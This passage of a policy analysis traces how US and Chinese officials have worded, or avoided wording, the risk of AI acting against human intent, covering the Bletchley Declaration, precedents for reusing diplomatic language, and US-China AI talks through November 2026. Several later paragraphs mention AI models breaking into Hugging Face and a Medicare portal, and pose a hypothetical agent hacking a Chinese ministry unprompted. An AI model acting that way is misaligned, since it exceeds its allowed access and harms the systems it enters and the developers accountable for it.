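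China proposed the new organisation on the day it published the plan, according to *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025). Xi raised it again that autumn at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, calling it the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to TechInformed, he said it could develop governance rules, and Chinese officials were considering Shanghai as its headquarters. Those rules could cover control risk, but Xi described the proposal in terms of cooperation and AI as a public good. Kratsios's objections to global governance would apply in full to the organisation, so the present US administration would find it very hard to join a Chinese text on control that the organisation produced.

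China's technical documents have gone further than its diplomatic ones. The standards committee's 2024 AI safety framework included loss of control among its risks, but that does not commit Chinese diplomats to repeating the warning abroad.

### Applying the tests to the Bletchley phrase

The table grades the strongest wording on control in these official statements. The American plan's grade is generous because it rests on an undefined term, "AI control systems".

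| Statement | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Commerce on CAISI | June 2025 | 2 |
| White House, AI Action Plan | July 2025 | 3 |
| Ma Zhaoxu at the Security Council | September 2025 | 3 |
| Michael Kratsios at the Security Council | September 2025 | 2 |
| Kratsios in New Delhi | February 2026 | 2 |
| White House, June order | June 2026 | 2 |
| Xi Jinping in Washington | September 2026 | 3 |

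None of them reaches the Bletchley Declaration's grade of 4. By the fourth test, the US and Chinese governments no longer use the phrase. Kratsios did not mention the Declaration in either speech, and it does not appear in the statement on CAISI or the June order.

This record contains no disavowal of the commitments. The closest is Vance's remark about the title of the conference. Withdrawing would not be difficult, since Britain added a note to the published list when New Zealand joined late and could presumably add another for a country that wanted to leave. The list includes both the United States and China.

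American policy partly contradicts the phrase and partly supports it. The June order provides for tests of cyber capability but not of whether a model follows its developer's intentions. CAISI's remit also omits such tests, at least from its examples. However, the Action Plan promotes research into controlling AI, for reasons that overlap with those in the Declaration. Chinese policy is more consistent with the phrase because it contains nothing comparable to Kratsios's attack on "speculative risks", although Chinese diplomats say no more about control risk than the Americans do.

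Funding is the hardest part to judge. The American institute continues under its new name, and the plan assigns it some of the control research. The research that governments called for at Bletchley continues in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio told the Security Council that the report has a mandate from 30 countries as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN. Its secretariat is in Britain. The work can therefore continue with little effort from the United States or China, which is a point in favour of the Declaration's design but not evidence that either government has kept its commitments.

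### Two readings of the record

On one reading, a commitment tied to a single administration is worth little. The Biden order lasted less than fifteen months, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office, so it would have been a mistake to rely on its requirement that American developers report their safety tests. The US government dropped "safety" from the name of its safety institute, and officials began to describe the subject as a fixation. Matt Clifford's account of the Bletchley talks fits this reading, since he thought the same agreement might have been impossible even six months later.

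The Chinese record is a problem for this view because it suggests that a phrase can drop out of use without a change of government. China had the same leader throughout, but its senior officials did not repeat the phrase about "alignment with human intent" at the Security Council or in Washington either. They repeated their own formula about human control. Officials tend to cite texts that they wrote or that serve a current aim, and the Bletchley sentence was a British draft that somebody had already weakened.

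On the other reading, the wording remains after policy changes because nobody bothers to withdraw it. The Declaration has stayed the same since January 2025, although US policy on frontier models has changed direction twice. By the summer of 2026, the administration was again arranging for the government to examine models before release. An official could have cited the Declaration's paragraph on frontier AI to justify this, at least the parts on cybersecurity.

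But the Trump administration does sometimes object publicly to language in multilateral texts. In the autumn of 2025, for example, it rejected references to the Sustainable Development Goals in UN drafts. Those references keep appearing in new drafts, so American diplomats have to take a position each time. The Bletchley phrase has not reappeared in any later shared text, so they have had little occasion to object to it publicly. Its survival is therefore better evidence that the administration has neglected the phrase than that it accepts it.

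The second reading still fits the control phrase better, mainly because the governments at Bletchley only recognised a risk, and leaving that statement in place takes no officials or money. A promise to act needs both, and a new government can end it by withholding either. The first reading is correct for the reporting duty in Biden's order and probably for the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

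We can't tell from either reading how the present administration would respond if a negotiator proposed the Bletchley sentence. Before June 2026, Kratsios could have called the risk speculative. American officials would now need another reason to refuse, most likely the one Tucker and colleagues offer, that the companies were careless.

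## How agreed wording has passed between multilateral and two-country texts

If a negotiator proposed the Bletchley sentence, the American side would at least be reading words its government had accepted before, which diplomats value. The United States and China have reused wording between large forums and their own two-country texts on commercial hacking, nuclear war and climate change. These cases give some idea of what familiar wording can achieve.

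### Why diplomats reuse wording

UN delegations reuse agreed wording partly out of routine. In training slides on UN documents, Cerniglia advises delegations following up an earlier resolution to download the adopted text and build the new draft on it. According to *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, a guide by the advocacy group C-Fam, the General Assembly adopts over 350 resolutions a year, about 80% of them by consensus. Few delegations could negotiate that many from scratch. When a phrase comes from an earlier text, ministries and lawyers at home have already cleared it, so delegates can spend their time on the rest.

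Reusing old wording also gives officials some protection from criticism. A diplomat accused of conceding something to the other side can answer that the government conceded it years ago. A government that refuses a sentence it once accepted has to explain what has changed, but this is often only a minor difficulty, because a new administration can say that voters chose a different policy. Governments can turn against even well-established language, as the United States did when it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals in 2025.

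According to C-Fam, however, if a state enters a reservation on a paragraph, other delegations can no longer treat that paragraph as agreed. An explanation of position can therefore have a lasting effect on whether a phrase counts as agreed wording, even when the text passes.

### What agreed language does not do in law

According to the United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, words are only proposals until a conference adopts them, and then they carry "the authority of the conference". That authority is mostly political, although international law sometimes holds a government to its own statements. Whether it does so depends little on how often the wording has appeared before.

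The leading case concerned French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, which Australia asked the International Court of Justice (1974) to stop. France did not appear in court. While the case was pending, its president told a press conference in July 1974 that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last. In September its foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to test underground from the next year, a statement that Australia's attorney-general thought fell far short of an undertaking. In October the French defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. The Court held that France had bound itself. It reasoned that a public declaration, spoken or written, creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound, even if the state gets nothing in return and no other state accepts or replies. However, the Court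 also said that not every public declaration creates an obligation, and that courts should read narrowly any statement that limits a state's own freedom.

The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, set out ten principles based largely on this judgment. A declaration binds a state only if its terms are "clear and specific" and the speaker has the power to commit the state. Presidents, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power because of their office. Other representatives may have it within their own fields if the state authorises them. A state cannot withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the declaration and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

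A sentence that only recognises a risk fails this test. France promised to stop doing something, and anyone could have seen whether it did. The governments at Bletchley said that substantial risks "may arise", which does not restrict what anyone may do and gives a court nothing to enforce, however many other documents repeat it.

Repeating a statement can matter when it contains a commitment. The Commission noted that the French statements bound France as a series, although perhaps none would have done so alone. It also described how the United States claimed rights over its continental shelf in 1945. Other states responded with similar claims, and by 1958 the idea was in a treaty. But those states were claiming seabed for themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to copy a text than states have to copy a warning about AI.

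### Commercial hacking, 2015

For years American officials had accused Chinese state hackers of stealing trade secrets from Western companies. According to Burke's *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (2021), they distinguished this from spying for national security, which they considered acceptable.

The first relevant text of 2015 did not address that complaint, as it contained nothing about commercial theft. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), dated 22 July, experts from 20 states, including the United States and China, recommended eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Among other things, they asked states not to damage critical infrastructure. Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, found that much of the report was recycled from earlier UN documents. The norms on infrastructure were new, and the United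 States had wanted them.

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington that neither government would use hacking to steal commercial secrets for the benefit of its companies. Each government published the pledge in its own list of results rather than in a joint document. The lists are the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The English wording of the pledge is identical in both except for the order of the two countries' names.

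In both lists, the two governments also welcome the UN experts' report, which the drafters had evidently used. The experts had asked states not to "conduct or knowingly support" certain attacks, and the two presidents used the same verbs. The experts had also asked states to respond to requests to mitigate malicious activity "emanating from their territory" when it was aimed at another state's critical infrastructure. The two governments kept that phrase but did not limit the commitment to critical infrastructure, so their version is broader. Because the United States had promoted parts of the UN text, American drafters may have been reusing wording their own government had supported.

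At their November meeting in Antalya, Turkey, the leaders of the G20 (2015) adopted the pledge on theft and welcomed the UN report.

| | UN experts, July | Obama and Xi, September | G20, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | "A State should not" | "neither country's government will" | "no country should" |
| Verbs | "conduct or knowingly support" | "conduct or knowingly support" | "conduct or support" |
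| What | Damage to critical infrastructure | "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" | "ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" |
| Purpose | Not mentioned | "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" | The same words |

The G20 replaced "cyber" with "ICT" (information and communications technologies), the experts' term. More importantly, it changed "will" to "should", which turned a promise about a government's own conduct into a standard for every government. The Chinese list already contained similar wording in a separate paragraph on trade, where the two governments affirmed what "states should not" do.

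Obama told reporters after the summit that the norms were "drafted by the United States", according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. The White House's *The 2015 G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015) described the result as building on the agreement with Xi. Burke doubts that the G20 would have agreed to as much without that agreement. By some estimates, China was responsible for over half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage, so a pledge without China would not have covered most of it, and China's consent was easier to get in a two-country negotiation.

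China also had a pressing reason to reach an agreement. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in 2014 and was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies in the weeks before Xi's visit. The Lowy Institute judged that the agreement narrowly averted the sanctions.

The evidence on compliance is mixed. In June 2016 the security company FireEye found that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen by 90% in two years, and Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that Beijing seemed to be keeping its word. But according to FireEye's study, *Redline Drawn* (2016), the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the September 2015 pledge. The company attributed it to Chinese military reforms, public exposure and American pressure. It also found 13 groups still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after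 the pledge. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned against taking the figures as proof that the agreement was working.

By 2018 observers disagreed about whether China was breaking the pledge. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which had studied the question with American and German partners, concluded in The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) that it was. A commentary published by CNAS (2018) found fairly little evidence of blatant violations, but only because the terms were so ambiguous. Obama and Xi had never defined the line between commercial spying and spying for national security. Burke points out that many technologies have both civilian and military uses, so China could class the theft of a jet engine design as a security matter. Burke also suggests that Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal one to Obama that expired when Trump took office.

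A later article in The Strategist reported that cyber operations against private companies had risen to four times their 2015 level and that most campaigns now targeted emerging economies. The figure is not limited to China, but it suggests that the G20 standard has had little effect on states in general, even though its wording spread quickly.

### The nuclear sentence, 1985 to 2022

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva on 21 November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had already used the line in speeches, and it is probably the best-known sentence in arms control. Russian officials proposed reaffirming it during Trump's first term, but the United States did not agree. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in Geneva in June 2021.

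On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued the sentence in a joint statement. These are the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. A conference to review the treaty had been due to open that month until the pandemic delayed it, and the five could expect complaints there about their slow progress on disarmament. Repeating a sentence that two of them had reaffirmed six months earlier took little effort and gave them something to present.

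The sentence is also easy to translate. The Chinese version, *he zhanzheng da bu ying ye da bu de*, means that nuclear war can't be won and can't be fought, and is as short and blunt as the English. The phrase "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" is less direct and harder to translate.

In November 2022 the sentence moved in the other direction, from the five powers' text to a meeting between the United States and China alone. The White House reported that Biden and Xi, meeting in Bali, had reiterated their agreement that a nuclear war should never be fought and can never be won. China's published account left this out. Beijing's position on nuclear war had not changed, so it presumably did not want to feature the point, which the White House had linked to Russian threats in Ukraine.

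The statement of January 2022 had no visible restraining effect. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert within days. Neither act contradicts the statement's sentence on nuclear war, because that sentence does not cover threats. The International Law Commission had made a similar point about the statements on nuclear weapons that the same five powers issued in April 1995. States without such weapons had doubted that those statements were binding, and the Commission thought the statements' content showed that they were right.

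### Climate wording, 2014 and 2023

The climate case is more complicated because wording moved in both directions. The 1992 UN climate convention says countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which in practice meant that rich countries had to do more. American negotiators came to object to a fixed division between rich and poor countries that gave China lighter obligations. In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi kept the phrase and added "in light of different national circumstances". China could still point to the principle it had always defended, while the United States could argue that a country's responsibilities change with its circumstances.

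Negotiators at the UN climate talks in Lima adopted the longer phrase a month later. The G20 leaders used it in Antalya in 2015, in the same communiqué as the pledge on hacking, and it went into the Paris Agreement that December with one extra "the". The United States and China had changed the wording of a multilateral principle in a two-country text, and their version became the standard one.

The Sunnylands statement of 14 November 2023 had a similar history. John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, the two governments' climate envoys, negotiated it before Biden and Xi met the next day. In it, the governments supported a goal that the G20 had set in New Delhi that September, to pursue efforts to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also planned to deploy renewables faster to replace coal, oil and gas in electricity generation, and said their next national climate targets would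 cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases.

The decision adopted at the COP28 climate conference in Dubai on 13 December has parallels to all three points. Governments called for tripling renewable capacity, encouraged targets that cover every sector and gas, and called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The last phrase was new and went further than the Sunnylands statement, which mentioned fossil fuels only in connection with electricity. The two countries also deserve limited credit for the tripling goal, since it was already in the G20 text and the host had campaigned for it. China accepted that goal in the final decision but did not join the voluntary pledge on tripling that over 100 countries made in Dubai.

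Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in 2025. That September Xi announced a Chinese target for 2035 that covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, as the Sunnylands statement had promised. China kept to this part of the joint text even though the United States had abandoned the policy behind it. It may have done so because the target suited it and many other countries expected one. The pledge on hacking was not kept as well after a similar change of American government.

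### What helped the wording to spread

Of the possible factors, deadlines have the strongest support in these cases. Sanctions were looming in 2015, the five nuclear powers faced a review conference, and the Sunnylands envoys had a presidential meeting the next day and COP28 two weeks later. Without a deadline, either government could have waited for a better text.

The speakers' rank also helped wording pass between texts. Presidents announced the hacking pledge, the nuclear sentence and the 2014 climate formula. Envoys produced the Sunnylands statement, which suggests that leaders need not announce the wording themselves if they are about to meet and have clearly approved it.

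Matching versions made the wording easy for other governments to copy without renegotiating it. The two governments published the Sunnylands statement in both languages, and the nuclear sentence works equally well in either. But identical words do not settle what a sentence means. In 2015 the English lists matched almost perfectly, and the two governments still did not share an understanding of "commercial".

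Follow-up bodies seem to matter less for spreading agreed wording than for putting it into practice. The hacking agreement came with a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline, and Sunnylands came with a working group on climate action, but the nuclear sentence spread without anything comparable. Even on compliance, their record is poor, since the cybercrime dialogue did not prevent the later dispute.

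Agreement by both powers probably matters more than any of this. In 2015, China, Russia and four Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct for information security, which the UN experts only "noted". The United States had accepted the experts' eleven norms but not the code. In a later UN text reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, states reaffirmed the norms but recorded only that "attention was drawn" to the code.

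In all three cases, the main new sentence went from two governments to a larger group. Likewise, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly noted the affirmation a year later. This makes sense because other governments have little reason to hold out once the two with the most at stake have agreed. The United States and China usually took smaller pieces from multilateral texts, such as a pair of verbs, a renewable energy goal, or a principle to which they added a clause. The Bali meeting is the only example here of the two taking a whole sentence from a larger group, and only one of them reported it.

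A bilateral acknowledgment based on the Bletchley sentence would move wording from a multilateral text to a two-country one, which is the less common direction. This is a weak reason for caution, since it rests on three cases, all known because the wording did spread. Attempts that failed in private talks would leave few documents to compare.

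## What the United States and China have said to each other about AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in at least five meetings between November 2023 and November 2026, and officials held one round of talks in Geneva solely on AI. None of the accounts the two governments published afterwards names the risk that AI might act against human intent. Only one official account, published after the 2024 Lima meeting, mentions multilateral texts on AI, and it uses none of their wording on human oversight.

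Such meetings seldom produce a joint document. Instead, each government publishes a readout, its own account of the meeting, and leaves out what it prefers not to publicize. If the same sentence appears in both readouts, officials almost certainly negotiated it beforehand, and it deserves nearly as much weight as a joint text. A minister's remark on television deserves much less, because the other government has not agreed to it.

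| Occasion | Wording or subject | Form | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | "risks of advanced AI systems" | Written, US | 1 |
| Woodside, November 2023 | Talks on AI, no risk named | Written, China | 0 |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Misuse of AI | Written, US | 2 |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Opportunities and risks | Written, China | 1 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Written, both | 3 |
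| Beijing, May 2026 | Keeping models from non-state actors | Aloud, US | 2 |
| Washington, September 2026 | "risks and benefits", incident channel | Written, both | 1 |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI "always under human control" | Aloud, China | 3 |
| New York, November 2026 | "human judgment firmly in command" | Aloud, US | 3 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI "always remains under human control" | Written, China | 3 |
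| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Guardrails | Aloud, US | 1 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Aloud, US | 3 |

Both governments put their names to the wording in only two of these rows. One concerns nuclear weapons and the other hardly mentions risk.

### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Their governments had accepted the Bletchley sentence on "unintended issues of control" two weeks earlier, but neither government's account of the meeting repeats it. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) reports that the two leaders affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI ..." and to improve AI safety through government talks. The word "advanced" suggests that the White House had the same models in mind as the governments at Bletchley, but the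 readout does not specify the risks.

The Chinese side published less. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) is two sentences long and says only that the leaders agreed to hold talks and where they did so. The Carnegie Endowment called the result "a modest deliverable" and noted that neither side had explained what form the talks would take.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Brookings calls this a mismatch and blames it for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more charitable explanation, that Beijing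 saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had used climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Chinese science ministry, which had represented China at Bletchley, took part only as a supporting agency.

The official accounts of the Geneva talks reflect these different purposes. The White House said that American officials had stressed the need for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and had raised concerns about its misuse, including by China. China acknowledged AI's opportunities and risks, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, and protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The White House's three adjectives are also in the title of the resolution that the General Assembly had adopted in March with both countries as sponsors. But Biden had already used them in the title of his executive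 order on AI, so the Americans may have been repeating their own wording.

### Lima

Biden and Xi's last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, produced the strongest wording on AI that the two governments have published together. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point.

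The line is grade 3 and very narrow. It covers one decision, which no nuclear power was known to be planning to hand to a machine, and does not apply to software that might warn a president of incoming missiles. It still went further than anything the two governments had agreed on before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 dialogue began, calls it their only concrete understanding on AI.

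The passage before it is the closest the two countries have come to citing a shared text in their own dealings. The White House says the leaders' agreement on AI builds on the earlier talks and on the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions. The leaders then affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve safety and international cooperation, and promote "AI for good for all".

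This referred only to the sponsorship of the resolutions and included none of their substance. The American resolution has a clause on human oversight that China had backed eight months earlier, and the drafters in Lima could have copied it in full. The nuclear line cannot have come from either resolution, since both exclude military uses. The two sponsorships seem to have served as a sign that the countries could already cooperate on AI, at a meeting where there were few such signs.

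The general sentence on risk also became vaguer after Woodside. It no longer includes "advanced," so "the risks of AI systems" covers a biased lending program as well as a frontier agent. "AI for good for all" sounds more like Chinese official language than American, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman used nearly the same phrase in September 2026. American officials may have accepted these changes in exchange for the nuclear line, but the wording alone can't establish that.

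Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the outcomes of the talks to that point as "modest". According to Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped run it survived the change of administration in 2025.

### From Beijing to New York

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, the two presidents had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue about it. The article's account of the talks does not mention any danger from AI.

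Part of the American account came from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that the talks would aim to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. This concern about misuse suits both governments because it attributes the danger to terrorists and criminals, so neither has to admit that its own companies' products might misbehave. At the time, OpenAI had not yet disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Bessent also called the two countries "AI superpowers" and said America was firmly in the lead.

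It then took four months to arrange a conversation. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, a Reuters report, cites two people briefed on the plans who expected a dialogue in mid-September, with Bessent leading the American side. It would have been the first official meeting devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office. A White House official replied that no AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September.

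AI came up anyway on Sunday 20 September, at trade talks in New York between Bessent, the US trade representative Jamieson Greer and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence about the AI discussions. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

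The two delegations were better matched than in Geneva, since both consisted mainly of tariff negotiators. That may help explain the wording that followed. Trade negotiators can quickly agree on a channel, a date and a name, but to agree on a sentence about what an AI system might do against its developers' wishes, they need someone present who is confident that it is true and can defend it to a sceptical minister.

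### Washington, September 2026

The White House published its account of the results of Xi's state visit late on 25 September, as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's release, Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), followed and lists AI seventh of the eight.

| | White House | Chinese release, as Xinhua reported it |
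|---|---|---|
| Status | The two countries "established" a dialogue | They "agreed to establish" one |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

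The sentences match too closely to be a coincidence, so officials must have negotiated one text and let each government insert its own name for the technology. That makes the White House's other claim, that both sides agreed to say "super intelligence", harder to believe. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) attributes that claim to the White House alone. Xinhua's report of the Chinese release does not mention it and uses "AI" throughout, as did the Chinese foreign ministry two days later. Perhaps Xi agreed in conversation to tolerate Trump's term, and the White House mistook that for an agreement that both sides would use it.

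The difference is partly cosmetic, but it could cause confusion in any sentence on control. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. If the two governments acknowledged that "SI" might escape control, the administration would mean any AI system, including an agent sent to look up medicine prices, but a reader who knew the older meaning would think the governments were discussing a machine that did not yet exist.

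"Risks and benefits" is grade 1. It is weaker even than the American readout of Woodside, which tied the risks to advanced systems. The Business Times reported that Xi had used much stronger words in the same building a day earlier, calling for AI to always be under human control. Neither account of the outcomes includes that wording. Either American negotiators declined it or the Chinese side never asked for it in writing. The first would be consistent with Trump's remarks that week that he did not want new guardrails, and the second with Beijing's habit of stating the principle in speeches without pursuing it further.

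After the summit both governments set opposing limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the United States was committed to talking but rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as answering that the UN should remain the main channel. He called the dialogue "integral" to a constructive relationship of strategic stability, the phrase the two presidents had adopted in May for their overall relations. China apparently still had the purpose that Geopolitechs attributed to it in 2024.

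Neither Kratsios nor Guo linked the dialogue to an existing text on AI. Doing so would have been awkward for Kratsios, since nearly every text he could have cited came from a forum his government distrusts. Guo had less reason to avoid it, because the United States co-sponsored China's own 2024 resolution and the Lima readout offered a model for mentioning it.

### What would count as an incident

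The channel is the more promising half of the September agreement, because a government can use it only by describing something that has happened. Some people in Washington have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Stan notes that the White House's fact sheet does not define "incident", and Berkowitz adds that nobody has said what sort of notice each side would give the other. By mid-November the governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

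According to the same article, Bessent thinks either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This is closer to control risk than anything in the fact sheet, because such an incident could involve a model doing something its owners did not want. It could equally involve criminals stealing the model.

Suppose an American company's AI agent, while doing an ordinary research task, breaks into the health ministry of a Chinese province. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and naturally suspect an intelligence agency. It would be useful for Washington to explain to Beijing that a company's agent did it without being told to. An American official who said this would be admitting, about one case, something neither government has yet written in general terms, which is that AI agents can act in ways nobody instructed.

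Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe it, because a government caught hacking would have every reason to say the same. Logs from the company might help, if it were willing to give them to China. Washington also couldn't warn anyone until the company noticed. In the Medicare case, a direct channel could have got OpenAI's notice to the right people sooner, but it would not have helped the company discover the break-in.

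If the governments kept to the American proposal from New York and reported only threats to national security, they would probably not report a break-in at a portal with non-sensitive statistics. Yet they would find it easiest to be candid about small cases like that.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent discussed control of AI in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

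American diplomats had preferred the term "human judgment" to "human control" in the talks on autonomous weapons. Bessent applied it to the technology in general, which removes the usual doubt about whether an official means only weapons. "Firmly" also implies that human judgment could lose some of its hold over the technology. The statement is still grade 3, because Bessent named a safeguard but no failure. But it is very close to Xi's wording, and a drafter could write a sentence covering both without much trouble.

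The line was in prepared remarks, so somebody at the Treasury had presumably cleared it, and it therefore carries more weight than an answer in an interview. It does not show that Kratsios or the president would accept it in a text with China. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". China's representative at Bletchley had addressed almost the same words to everyone present, whereas Xi presented this as a joint task for the two countries.

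The Chinese readout records no reply from Trump to Xi's statement on human control. Trump's remarks in it are about keeping up momentum in the relationship and about Taiwan, where he says the United States does not support independence. Beijing publicised that statement because it liked it, and would have had good reason to include Trump's agreement on human control if he had given it explicitly. Readouts are selective, so the omission isn't conclusive, but the statement on human control is best treated as Xi's alone.

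In his own oral account, Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum guardrails" instead. "Joint" suggests that the same measures would bind both countries, while "minimum" suggests a low standard that each could already meet. BigGo adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into what it meant.

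The remark gets a generous grade of 1 because mentioning guardrails implies that there is a risk. Its tone differed from September's. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day. The two positions are compatible if he meant an arrangement between only the United States and China.

Bessent gave the most specific account, which was about weapons. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne. In the same sentence he said SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he worded the agreement differently, saying that "no major military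 operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different promises. A rule on any military decision would apply even to a ship's defences against incoming missiles, which may have only seconds to fire, while a rule on major actions would not. The last version would require almost nothing, because no government launches a major operation without a human being involved somewhere. Bessent's interview does not show what wording, if any, the presidents agreed on.

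Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the understanding on human control of military AI appears in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The White House does not appear to have issued a fact sheet like September's. While Bessent was describing the agreement on television, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. A government can accept a principle and still refuse a treaty, and the resistance in Geneva suggests that Washington would want such an understanding to stay non-binding.

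The leaders could put things in writing that day when they wanted to. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four short points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The three presidents repeat the 1985 sentence on nuclear war and plan a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

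None of the points mentions AI. The Lima understanding on human control would have fitted under the last one, and both Washington and Beijing had already accepted it. Russia had not been part of it and may have objected. It is also possible that nobody thought of including it, or that the Trump administration did not want to repeat something Biden had negotiated. The Lima understanding is the only written commitment the two countries have made on human control of AI, and it went unmentioned at the first summit in two years where they discussed nuclear war and military AI on the same day.

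Bessent's interview also shows that he talks about danger differently when the subject is China. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Ten days earlier in New York, the concern had been keeping the technology itself under command, whoever made it. An administration that holds both views can sign a sentence about misuse more easily than one about control, because a sentence about control also applies to American models, which were the ones that had broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

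### The dialogue's November session

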